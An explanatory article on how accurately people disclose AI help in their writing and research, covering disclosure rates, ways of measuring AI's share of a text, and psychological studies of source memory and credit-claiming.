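# How accurately people report how much AI contributed to their work

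## What a report of AI use claims and how it can be checked

Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people have used chatbots and similar AI tools to write essays, scientific papers, computer code and survey answers. Many journals, conferences, schools and employers now ask them to say so. A *disclosure* is an author's statement to a journal, conference, teacher or reader about AI use in a particular work. A *self-report* is any account a person gives of their own AI use, including disclosures and survey answers. Self-reports can be inaccurate. People forget which parts came from the AI, or credit themselves for work they shared with it. Some hide use that might count against them, and others interpret the disclosure rule differently from the people who wrote it.

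To judge whether a self-report is accurate, we first need to know what it claims. A person may claim that they used AI at all, that they used it for certain tasks, that it produced certain parts of the work, or that it contributed a certain amount. A student who writes "I used ChatGPT to check my grammar" but also had it draft the conclusion is right about using AI and wrong about the tasks. Another student may name both tasks correctly but say the chatbot wrote a tenth of the essay when it wrote half.

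### Whether, for what, and where

People's answers about whether they used AI vary with the wording of the question. *Co-Writing with AI* (Bodei, Brumby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 students at UK universities and asked about their AI use in three ways. When asked about habitual use in written assessments, 23% reported none. When asked about each stage of writing, from finding ideas to reviewing a draft, only 9% reported using AI at no stage. When asked how often they used AI, 6% answered not at all. The students could have answered all three questions honestly. More of them used AI for finding ideas (55%) than for drafting (44%), and a student who thinks of "using AI" as having it write text may remember the brainstorming only when a checklist names it.

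People who report using AI also need to specify the period and the unit of work, because admitting to having used it for a kind of work is very different from admitting to having used it on a particular piece. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who take part in online studies for money. Of these people, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it played a part in only 1% of the studies they submitted.

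Disclosures of AI use in science mostly name the tasks AI was used for. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, requires a section on AI use in every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of these sections. One mentioned AI only as part of the paper's method. They sorted the other 159 by the AI's largest reported contribution: help with the writing (61), help with code (37), help with the research itself, such as ideas or analysis (37), and research work that the AI did largely on its own (24). No section reported using no AI, so readers can distinguish these disclosures only by the tasks and the amount of AI use they describe.

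The statements usually leave out how much the AI did. Most describe it as having "assisted" or "helped", and Leysen and colleagues point out that these words fit any share of the work, since a co-author who ran nearly all the experiments also helped to run them. Some task names are also vague. "Data generation" doesn't specify which data the AI generated or what for, and help with "writing this paper" may mean polishing sentences or working out the argument. Leysen and colleagues classified vague statements at the lowest level of use the wording allowed, so their count of heavy use is, if anything, too low.

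Authors have little reason to think of saying which parts of their work came from the AI. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) analysed 13,867 disclosures from two earlier conferences for seven kinds of detail, including the task, the name of the model, the tasks done without AI and how people checked the output. They drew up the list from conference guidelines and earlier proposals, then added two entries after trying it on 110 real disclosures. The list doesn't include which passages came from the AI or what share of the work they made up. Yet readers seem to care about the share. The 109 computer scientists in the same study rated disclosure about half a point more necessary, on a five-point scale, when the AI had done most of the work under loose supervision.

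Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026. It says that a language model polished the text and had no part in the ideas or the experimental design. If any of those authors also asked a chatbot for ideas, they correctly reported that they used AI but misreported what they used it for.

### Errors, and two rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a chatbot wrote 30% of each of a hundred students' essays, and the students estimate its share. If their answers range from 10% to 50% but average 30%, the errors are random, and the average is accurate even though any one answer may be far off. If the answers average 20%, they are also biased, and asking ten thousand students instead of a hundred will not remove the bias.

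Honest mistakes can bias the results of a yes-or-no question. Suppose 90 of 100 students used AI, and one in ten users and one in ten non-users answer wrongly by mistake. Then 81 users and one non-user say yes. The survey gives 82% instead of 90%, and it looks as though some students were hiding their AI use. When nearly everyone uses AI, almost all the mistakes come from users who say no, because there are few non-users who could wrongly say yes.

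Under-reporting means leaving out AI use, denying it, or understating it. The opposite is a *false disclosure*, a statement that credits AI with something the person did alone. For example, an author might paste in a stock sentence about language polishing out of caution, without having used a chatbot. The two errors partly cancel when reports are totaled, which is a reason to count them separately.

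Suppose a journal has published 1,000 papers, 600 of which had help from AI. Disclosures of AI use appear in 240 papers, but 12 of those papers had no help from AI. The *disclosure rate*, the share of all works that carry a disclosure of AI use, is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. The *reporting rate*, the share of AI-assisted works whose authors disclose the AI use, is 228 out of 600, or 38%. If only 300 papers had help from AI and everything else stayed the same, the disclosure rate would still be 24%, but the reporting rate would be 228 out of 300, or 76%. An editor who only counts disclosures therefore can't tell how often authors who use AI disclose it.

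If there are no false disclosures, the reporting rate is the disclosure rate divided by the share of works that AI assisted. Disclosures are easy to count, but most of the difficulty in this subject is in finding the share of works that AI assisted, which requires other evidence. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. The reporting rate at ICLR was 64% if AI assisted every submission, but 80% if it assisted only 80% of them. The gap between the two conferences may mean that ICLR authors were more open about using AI, that they used it more, or that a separate section in the paper prompts more disclosures than the checklist that EMNLP also accepted.

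### How much came from the AI

The *extent of AI contribution*, or how much of a work came from the AI, can mean different things. For example, an author might ask a chatbot what to argue in a 1,000-word report and use all five points it supplies. The author writes 700 words, pastes in 300 from the chatbot, and then rewrites half of the pasted text without changing its length. The chatbot contributed all of the points, 30% of the words in the draft, and 15% of the words in the final report.

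| Way of counting | Calculation | The AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's words that survive in the final text | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Chatbot's words that the author inserted | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Points that came from the chatbot | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| What would differ had the author used no AI | no one observed it | unknown |

The table's four rows cover three meanings: text (in two versions), ideas, and the difference that the AI made. That difference depends on what the author would have written without the AI. The author might have found none of the report's five points, or might have found four, in which case the AI changed a fifth of the argument and perhaps saved some time. Nobody can rerun a single report to find out, so the author can only guess, and that guess may not match the answers about text and ideas. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked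 47 people who had written a short piece with an AI suggestion on the screen what they had done with it. Thirty-seven said they had used it, and 28 said they would have answered differently without it. So at least nine people reported using the suggestion but did not say that it had changed their answer.

Even a count of text depends on the counting rule. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* calculates AI's share of code completion by dividing the characters programmers accept from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones they type by hand. Pasted characters do not count. The person who wrote the 1,000-word report typed 850 words, including the rewriting, and pasted everything that came from the chatbot, so the AI's share under this rule is zero. If the same 300 words had been accepted suggestions, the share would be 300 out of 1,150, or 26%. Google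 now says that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Readers need the counting rule to know what has tripled. A character count also doesn't show who decided what the program should do.

Counting is harder still when the AI edits words that a person wrote. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures the scope of the editing, which is the share of words the AI affected, and its intensity, which is how much those words changed on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the two to get the overall magnitude. An author who had the AI lightly edit 60% of a paper's words, at intensity 0.2, would therefore report the same magnitude, 0.12, as one who had it heavily rewrite 15% of them, at intensity 0.8.

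*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) notes that no established method exists for measuring a person's contribution, and suggests measuring how much easier the final text is to predict once one knows what the person typed. A language model can score how improbable a text is. If the score is 100 without the person's prompt and 40 with it, the prompt accounts for 60% of the text's information, which is taken as the human share. But *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) showed how much this figure depends on the prompt the evaluator has. With one prompt, a set of articles scored 85% human on average, and with another, the same set scored 15%.

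Which figure an honest author should give for the 1,000-word report depends on how the reader will use it. A teacher who wants to know whether a student can build an argument needs the 100%, and telling them "about 15%" would be true but misleading. Someone collecting human-written text cares more about the 15%, though even that figure counts the rewritten half as wholly human when it may follow the chatbot sentence by sentence. The 30% is of little use to either of them. The author would serve both readers better by replacing the single percentage with a sentence that names the units, such as "The chatbot supplied all five points, and about 150 of its words remain."

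Researchers who check such figures can make the same mistake. If an author answers 15% and a record of the work shows 300 pasted words, the author and the researcher may only have counted differently, even if the author seems to have under-reported by half.

### Measuring the overlap between two texts

Researchers who have both the AI's text and the finished text can compute how similar they are. Three measures recur in the experiments on how writers share credit with AI. They can be illustrated with a made-up example in which the AI writes "the new bus lane cut travel time by ten minutes" and a person then writes "the new bus lane cut journeys by ten minutes".

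**ROUGE-3** counts three-word sequences. The AI's ten-word sentence contains eight, starting with "the new bus" and "new bus lane". Four of them also occur in the person's sentence, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5. This version, called recall, divides by the number of sequences in the AI's text, so it measures the share of the AI's output that reached the final text, not the share of the final text that came from the AI. If an author builds a 300-word essay entirely by copying from 3,000 words of chatbot output, the recall is only about a tenth.

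**Jaccard overlap** is the number of distinct words that both texts contain divided by the number that occur in either. The two sentences share eight words and contain eleven between them, so the overlap is 8/11, or 0.73. Word order doesn't affect it, so scrambling the person's sentence could bring ROUGE-3 down to zero but would leave the Jaccard overlap at 0.73.

**Cosine similarity of embeddings** is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two lists, one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is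 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The measures give different results when a writer paraphrases. "Commuters now arrive ten minutes sooner thanks to the dedicated bus lane" shares no three-word sequence with the AI's sentence, so ROUGE-3 is zero. The Jaccard overlap falls to 5/17, or 0.29. A good embedding would still place the two sentences close together. A writer who took the AI's idea but not its wording would therefore appear to have worked independently if judged by ROUGE-3, but not if judged by cosine similarity.

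A person's text may resemble an AI's because it draws on the AI's text or only because both are about the same subject, such as a bus lane. Two people describing the same event will use its names and usual vocabulary, answer the same question in much the same order, and fill the gaps with the same common words. We should therefore expect their texts to be very similar even if neither has seen the other's. A similarity score means little unless we know what it would have been without AI.

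In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, each participant wrote two pieces about the same short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The researchers scored the unaided pieces against the suggestion that other participants had seen for that task. Jaccard overlap averaged 0.108 with the suggestion and 0.093 without it, so about 86% of the measured overlap arose with no AI text to copy. Cosine similarity averaged 0.676 with the suggestion and 0.642 without it, a difference small enough to be chance in a group of that size. Nearly all of the 0.676 comes from writing about the same story, though a reader who saw only that score might conclude that the AI wrote two-thirds of the text.

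Overlap can also mislead because chatbots repeat what people tell them. If a writer types an argument into the chat and the chatbot returns a tidier version, a simple comparison counts the writer's own material as the AI's. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) recorded 302 people writing essays with a chatbot. Before comparing the chatbot's replies with each essay, they removed whatever restated the writer's earlier messages.

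### Yardsticks for checking a self-report

Checking a self-report requires other evidence of what the person did. Researchers have four main kinds, and none can test every claim a person might make about AI use.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers supply the AI and keep its output, so they know what each person saw. They can also give AI to a random subset of people and estimate how the group's work would have differed without it, though they can't do this for an individual. The main weakness is that people write short assigned pieces for pay, with no grade or publication at stake, so they have little reason to hide anything.

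A *log* is a record made during the work, such as keystrokes, a chat history or a version history. Some researchers obtain logs by *data donation*, in which participants download their own usage records from a service and hand them over. Logs can show whether someone used AI, for which tasks, and which passages they pasted, but they cover only the tools that produced them. Among the people who donated ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% said they used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no histories from those services. They also could not verify what people did with ChatGPT's output.

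A *detector* is software that estimates whether AI produced a document or a collection of documents, using only the text. It needs no cooperation from the author, so it is the usual tool for checking published papers. Its main weakness is that it can analyze only the wording, and it makes mistakes even about that. In the 1,000-word report, a flawless detector would find the 150 surviving words but no trace of the five points. Most detectors also give one result per text, so they can't check a claim about parts of it. Bao and colleagues built a detector that scores individual words. Given one word that an AI edited and one that it left alone, the detector scores the edited word higher about 88% of the time. This is accurate enough to show roughly where the editing is, but far too unreliable to contradict an author about a particular sentence.

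Indirect survey questions protect people who would rather not admit to using AI. In a *list experiment*, respondents say only how many statements on a list are true of them, so they don't reveal their answer to the sensitive one. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed online workers, 11.3% said outright that they had used AI on a study. A list experiment with other workers from the same pool put the figure at 14.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The main weakness of indirect questions is that they yield only an estimate for a group, usually a rough one. They can also correct only for embarrassment. Respondents who have forgotten using AI, or who don't think brainstorming with a chatbot counts, will give the same wrong answer to an indirect question as to a direct one.

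## Remembering which ideas and sentences came from the AI

Even authors who want to disclose everything can report only what they remember. Someone who brainstorms with a chatbot on Monday and writes a report on Thursday may remember every idea in it but not which ones the chatbot suggested. *Source memory*, the memory of where an idea or sentence came from, can fail even when people remember the idea or sentence itself. Psychologists have studied such failures for decades in people who brainstorm with each other, and their work explains much of what happens when people brainstorm with a chatbot.

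### How people work out where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay argued in *Source Monitoring* (1993) that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, rather than retrieving a label that names the source. These qualities include sights and sounds, the time and place, the feelings that went with the event, and traces of the mental work involved. For example, you probably wrote a sentence if you remember discarding two earlier versions of it, and probably didn't if you remember it appearing in a chat window.

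Even vague clues can help people identify a source. In an experiment described in *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, people often named the right source for items they knew they had encountered before, without recalling any details.

When the clues don't separate the sources, people rely on cruder signs, such as how familiar an idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. Working with a chatbot makes this more likely, because its replies answer the writer's own questions, usually in fluent prose, and the writer often pastes them among their own sentences. After a round of editing, few clues may remain about who wrote what.

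People also remember what they produced themselves better than what they read or heard, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. This may lead them to assume that an idea they only faintly remember was probably someone else's. Hollins, Lange and colleagues note in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016) that when people wrongly believe they have encountered a new item before, they mostly attribute it to another person, a tendency known as the "it-had-to-be-you" effect.

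### Claiming a partner's ideas, and giving away one's own

*Unconscious plagiarism*, or cryptomnesia, means presenting someone else's idea as one's own without realising it. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the standard test in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to list the examples they had given, and afterwards to think of new ones that nobody in the group had said. According to Ronald Kellogg, a psychologist quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014), 75% of the students listed at least one of another student's examples as their own, and 70% offered at least one old example as new.

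Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports an error rate of only 3 to 9% in the same experiments. That is the share of answers that were errors, whereas the 75% is the share of people who made at least one. A person who gives 16 answers, each with an 8% chance of being someone else's, has a 74% chance of making at least one such error. Some of the errors may have been guesses, because Brown and Murphy required the students to list as many examples as they had originally given.

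People also plagiarize unconsciously when their partner is a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in puzzles, and they later plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The task was also different, so the computer may not be the reason. Landau and Marsh found in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm* (1997) that people claimed more of their partner's answers when the two sets were hard to tell apart, and fewer when they were easy to tell apart. The source-monitoring account predicts this result, and Gingerich and Sullivan judged that account the most plausible explanation of unconscious plagiarism in their review, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013).

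People are especially likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on it. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had students in groups of four think of new uses for objects such as a brick. Each student then wrote down three improvements to each idea in one set of the group's ideas, imagined the ideas in a second set, and did not return to a third. A week later, the students tried to list the ideas that they had originally thought of, with instructions not to guess. In a full group, each set included 12 ideas from other people. On average, the 27 students claimed 0.26 of these 12 ideas (2%) in the set they had not returned to, 0.50 (4%) in the set they had imagined, and about 1.36 (11%) in the set they had improved.

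Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, so people later mistake memories of improving an idea for memories of inventing it. They ruled out personal relevance as the cause, because students claimed improved ideas as their own equally often whether they had adapted them for themselves or for an older adult. They also ruled out the added detail, because in an earlier study people who imagined ideas that someone else had improved didn't claim them unusually often. Trying harder may not help much, because Stark, Perfect and Newstead found the same pattern in *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005) when they offered people money to avoid such errors.

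Writing up a chatbot's suggestion is much like improving a partner's idea, so we should expect chatbot users to claim, in good faith, many such ideas as their own.

But people also credit their own ideas to others. Brown and Murphy's test can't detect this, because participants try to recall only their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of people take turns naming examples of categories such as fruit, then later list their own answers in one column and their partner's in another. Of the answers they recalled after one day, people put 6.3% of their own in their partner's column and 9.4% of their partner's in their own column. After a week, the figures were 17.2% and 22.1%. Only 19 people completed this experiment, and the difference between the two error rates could be due to chance, but both rates more than doubled in six days.

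Accuracy also depends on whose ideas people are asked to list. In another experiment, Hollins and colleagues asked some people only for their own answers and others only for their partner's. Those who listed their partner's answers recalled fewer correctly and made about twice as many source errors, because their own answers came to mind more readily. Disclosing AI use is like listing a partner's answers. If people treat a chatbot as they treat a human partner, an honest author will leave out some of what it contributed and include a few ideas it didn't contribute.

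### Forty ideas, with and without a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues ran the main experiment on source memory with AI. They recruited 184 adults in the United States and Britain, three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. For each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, participants came up with five ideas of one to three keywords. They used a chatbot for half of the problems and worked alone on the others. They then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, again with the chatbot for half of them.

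Every participant therefore worked in four ways, depending on whether the AI helped with the idea, the sentence, both or neither. For example, when asked how students could divide a group essay fairly, one participant thought of "each writes a paragraph" and had the chatbot turn it into a sentence. When people used the chatbot, the software let them paste its text and delete parts of it but not type, and when they worked without it, they could type but not paste.

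About six days later, the participants took an unannounced memory test. Only 18 guessed beforehand that it would be about remembering their earlier work. The participants saw their 40 sentences, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself.

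People usually recognised their work, though less often when AI had helped. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people recognised 97.6% of the sentences when they had used no AI and 87.9% when they had used it for both steps. Similarly, in an essay-writing experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, described in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), people who used AI were worse at recalling what they had just written.

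Memory for the source was worse than memory for the sentences, and it depended heavily on how the person had worked:

| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model. In the raw data, participants named the right source for 65.8% of ideas and 72.8% of sentences. The model's four estimates for sentences average 85%, well above the raw figure, so the table is more useful for comparing the four ways of working than for judging overall accuracy.

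In the largest drop Zindulka and colleagues report, the odds of a correct answer about the idea were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence than when the person did both. The share of correct answers fell by about 55 percentage points, from 92.4% to about 38%. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so when the person did both steps, the odds were 92.4/7.6, or about 12.2. Reducing that by 95% leaves 0.61, which means 61 right answers for every 100 wrong ones, or 38% of all answers.

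When people had written up the AI's ideas themselves, they later claimed 62% of those ideas as their own, much as Perfect and Stark's work would lead us to expect. They were right only 38% of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time, so they had not simply forgotten whose ideas they were. But they also credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, people misremembered who wrote the sentence about equally often in each direction. They claimed 20% of the sentences the AI had written from their ideas, and credited the AI with 21% of those they had written from its ideas.

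The errors about ideas make sense if people inferred an idea's source from the sentence, which was all they had in front of them. To check this, we can calculate from the table how often people said an idea had come with AI support. When they had written the sentence themselves, they said this of 8% of their own ideas and 38% of the AI's. When the AI had written the sentence, they said it of 36% of their own ideas and 79% of the AI's. The sentence's author therefore influenced their answers about the idea almost as much as the idea's true source did. Having the AI write the sentence raised the figure by 28 or 42 percentage points, and having it supply the idea raised the figure by 30 or 43.

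The reverse effect was much weaker. When people judged who had written the sentence, the source of the idea changed their answers by only about 11 points, compared with about 70 for the sentence's true source.

People may have done better in the first and last rows without remembering more. Someone who has forgotten where an idea came from, but assumes it came from whoever wrote the sentence, will always be right if one source supplied both and always wrong otherwise. Zindulka and colleagues advise people who must rely on memory to do both steps alone or both with AI. This may well make their reports more accurate, but perhaps only because it makes a common assumption true, without helping them remember more.

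### Separating memory from guessing

Participants could have worked out who wrote a sentence from its style, without remembering. When asked about their strategies, 58% mentioned style, including tone, length and whether the text was in British or American English. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that style explains much, because people in other studies could identify AI-written text only 50 to 55% of the time, while their own participants correctly identified the source of 79 to 92% of the sentences. But recognising your own writing is surely easier than telling whether a stranger's text came from an AI, so style may have helped more than this comparison suggests.

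Guessing also produces correct answers, and Zindulka and colleagues fitted a second model to separate it from memory. The model assumes that a person who recognises a sentence either remembers the source or guesses. For ideas, they estimated the chance of remembering at 0.39 and the chance of guessing "AI" otherwise at 0.43. For sentences, the two figures were 0.62 and 0.60. The expected accuracy follows from these numbers:

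| Item | Remembered | Guessed correctly | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own idea | 0.39 | 0.61 × 0.57 = 0.35 | 74% |
| AI's idea | 0.39 | 0.61 × 0.43 = 0.26 | 65% |
| Own sentence | 0.62 | 0.38 × 0.40 = 0.15 | 77% |
| AI's sentence | 0.62 | 0.38 × 0.60 = 0.23 | 85% |

People remember the source of an idea only 39% of the time, but their expected accuracy averages about 70% because some of their guesses are correct. Lucky guesses therefore make up more than two in five correct answers about ideas, compared with just under a quarter of those about sentences.

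When people were unsure, they tended to claim ideas as their own and credit sentences to the AI. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea feels like one's own thought, especially after one has developed it, whereas a polished sentence seems more like something a chatbot would write. An honest author who guesses this way will understate the AI's part in the thinking and overstate its part in the wording.

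The model assumes that people remember the sources of all ideas equally well, however they worked, so it can't account for the worst result in the experiment, which was 37.7% correct answers for AI ideas that people wrote up themselves. Even if everyone who had forgotten the source of an AI idea guessed that it was their own, the model would still predict 39%. Many of those people probably had a false impression that the idea was theirs, which the model doesn't allow for. The model also doesn't compare memory with and without AI. It shows that people remembered the sources of sentences better than those of ideas, which is unsurprising because the test displayed only the sentences.

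### Confidence in wrong answers

Teachers and editors may not be able to rely on how sure an author feels about what came from the AI. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the AI had supplied the idea and they had written it up themselves, their average confidence was 80, but only 38% of their answers were right. When they had done both steps alone, their average confidence was 85, and 92% of their answers were right.

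Confidence also did not help identify correct answers about ideas when the idea and the sentence came from different sources. People were 0.8 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong about AI ideas in their own words, and 1.7 points more confident for their own ideas in the AI's words. Both differences could be due to chance. Confidence was more informative about ideas when the idea and the sentence had the same source. For sentences, it was somewhat informative in all four cases, with people 6 to 11 points more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

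At the end, participants estimated what percentage of the ideas and sentences they had assigned correctly. Zindulka and colleagues report that people overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative to the actual scores, so a person who got 60% of the ideas right and guessed 67% would have overestimated by about 12%, or 7 percentage points.

Even this comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because their actual scores also depended on recognising 20 new sentences as new, while the final questions asked only how well they had assigned ideas and texts to their sources. More worryingly, people who thought they had done well on ideas had barely done better than the rest. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.13 for ideas, weak enough to be chance, and 0.25 for sentences.

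### What carries over to real disclosures

Nobody seems to have published a replication of this experiment, with the same delay or a different one. Anyone applying it to real disclosures therefore has to judge how each feature of the test affected the results.

The ideas were typically three words long, and participants produced 40 of them in a session that took about 75 minutes, including the writing. A researcher who spends a month on a hypothesis will have many more memories to draw on, such as the conversation in which it first came up. But longer work also gives people more time to develop the AI's suggestions, and Perfect and Stark's experiments indicate that developing a suggestion makes people more likely to claim it as their own. The results are probably most relevant to small contributions, such as an example, a counterargument or a heading.

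The rule about pasting could have raised or lowered accuracy. Participants could use their memory of pasting or typing a sentence as a clue to its source, which ordinary writers lose when they type out and reword a chatbot's suggestion. But the rule also made the source of some ideas unclear. Participants who thought of an idea themselves while using the chatbot couldn't type it themselves. They had to get the chatbot to produce it and then paste the reply. The researchers would have recorded that as an idea made with AI, so a participant who correctly remembered thinking of it first would have been marked wrong. If this happened often, the 62% is too high.

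The delay between doing the work and disclosing AI use varies. A student may fill in a form an hour after finishing an essay, while an author may have to describe AI use in a manuscript drafted months earlier, before the journal had a rule about it. The best evidence on delay comes from Hollins and colleagues, whose participants worked in pairs and made more than twice as many source errors after a week as after a day. This suggests that prompt disclosures would be considerably more accurate, though each participant's partner was a person, not an AI, and the ideas were single words.

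In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the readers whose text named AI as its source said that no source had been provided. They may not have noticed the label. A writer who has just typed a prompt is less likely to miss that the text came from AI.

The test also asked about the source only when people remembered working on a sentence, so it left out what they had forgotten entirely. When AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence, participants failed to recognise about 12% of their sentences. They named the right source for 79% of the ideas they recognised, which is about 70% of all the ideas in that group. Similarly, when writers look over a finished essay and don't remember producing a passage, they may conclude that the AI wrote it, or may not think about it at all.

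Real authors have some advantages, since they can look back at a saved chat and can take notes if they know from the start that they will have to disclose AI use. Zindulka and colleagues did not test whether an advance warning would have helped.

The biggest difference is that a disclosure is usually just a summary. To write "I used a chatbot to find ideas", an author only has to remember having done so, which is easy even for people who misremember where many of the individual ideas came from. The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt honest statements about whether someone used AI or for which tasks, but good reason to doubt statements about which ideas came from the AI and some reason to doubt estimates of how many did.

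When people estimate how many of their ideas or sentences came from the AI, their errors can partly cancel. Suppose a document contains equal numbers of the four kinds of item in the experiment, so the AI supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. If its author judged each item as the participants did and added up the answers, they would credit the AI with 40% of the ideas and 50% of the sentences. The total for sentences would be correct even though about 15% of the individual answers were wrong.

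The total can be badly wrong when someone works in only one of these ways. At the same error rates, an author who took every idea from the AI and wrote every sentence alone would credit it with 38% of the ideas instead of 100%. An author who came up with every idea and had the AI write every sentence would credit it with 36% of the ideas instead of none. These are probably worst cases, because a person who always works the same way can remember the habit and apply it to every item. The participants couldn't do that because they switched between four ways of working.

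## How people divide credit between themselves and the AI

A writer who remembers every message in a chat can still claim too much credit for the result. Suppose a chatbot drafts a cover letter, and the applicant cuts two paragraphs and adds a story from an old job. Even if the applicant knows who wrote each sentence, they still have to judge how much of the letter is their own work.

Studies of credit mix three questions: who produced the text, whose work it feels like, and who should be named. The first is a question of fact, which a complete log could settle once people agree on what to count. The second is about the writer's sense of ownership, as psychologists call it, and the third is a matter of convention. The answers can differ without anyone lying. When a president delivers a speech that an aide wrote, the president may feel that it is theirs, and by custom only the president's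 name goes on it. A disclosure of AI use is supposed to tell readers who produced the text, but most of the experiments on writing with AI asked people the other two questions.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

*Egocentric biases in availability and attribution* (Ross and Sicoly, 2013, a reprint of their 1979 article) opens with the example of two people who finish a project together and each feel entitled to be first author. Ross and Sicoly asked husbands and wives separately how much each of them contributed to household activities. For most activities, the shares the spouses claimed for themselves added up to more than 100%.

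Their explanation is *availability*, the ease with which examples come to mind. People witness all of their own effort, including the planning and false starts, but only part of their partner's, so they remember more of their own contributions. The spouses did recall more examples of what they had done themselves. They also claimed too much responsibility for unwelcome things, such as starting arguments, which vanity doesn't easily explain.

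The excess grows with the size of the group. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley predicted this from the same explanation in *Many hands make overlooked work*, because a larger group has more people whose work one can overlook. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40* reports that members' claims added up to more than 140% in some of their teams of eight or more. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, the researchers also found more overclaiming on academic papers with more authors. The site quotes Schroeder as saying that people who overclaim "think their reporting is accurate."

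Honest people could produce these totals by overlooking some of their teammates' work. Suppose everyone in a team does the same amount of work, and each person counts all of their own work but only two-thirds of everyone else's. In a pair, each person then claims 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60%, and the claims add up to 120%. In a team of eight, each claims 1/(1 + 7 × 2/3), or about 18%, and the claims add up to 141%. The larger team's total is higher even though its members are no more forgetful or conceited than the pair.

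Chicago Booth Review's *Why teams overinflate their contributions* reports that people claimed less for themselves when they first estimated what the others had done, and even when they only listed the others' names. This would be expected if people overclaim because they overlook others.

### A partner that makes no claim

Adding up the shares people claim can reveal overclaiming without a record of who did what. If two people claim 120% between them, at least one has claimed too much, but the total doesn't show which one. A total of 100% doesn't prove that the claims are right, since two people who say they did 60% and 40% may have done 40% and 60%.

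Checking whether collaborators' separate estimates of their own shares add up to 100% doesn't work with a chatbot, because it makes no estimate of its own. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 professional writers about working with AI for *It was 80% me, 20% AI*. The split in the title illustrates the problem, since two figures supplied by one person add up to 100% however wrong they are. Asking the chatbot for an estimate wouldn't help much, because it usually has no record of what the writer did with its text after copying it out of the chat.

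Researchers have to check a writer's claim against logs instead of a second person's claim. Logs are better in one respect, because they can show how far off an individual writer is, and in which direction. But they record messages and text, whereas people who divide credit may be thinking of effort. If a chatbot produces 500 words in a few seconds and a writer then spends two hours checking and rearranging them, the writer might honestly claim 95% of the work, even though a log of the wording would put the writer's share far lower. Before calling this overclaiming, a researcher would have to establish that the writer was answering a question about wording.

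### Leaving the AI off the byline

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied the feeling of ownership separately from the decision about whom to name as author. In their first experiment, in July 2022, 30 people produced four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York. They wrote one card themselves and used GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, for the other three. For one of these they changed up to 30 words of an AI draft, for another they chose from three finished cards, and for the third they accepted the card as it was. They then posted all four on a blog-style website with an empty box for the author.

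Participants also marked who each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI". They placed all three kinds of AI card much closer to the "AI" end than the card they had written themselves. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 people named the AI as an author, alone or alongside themselves. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

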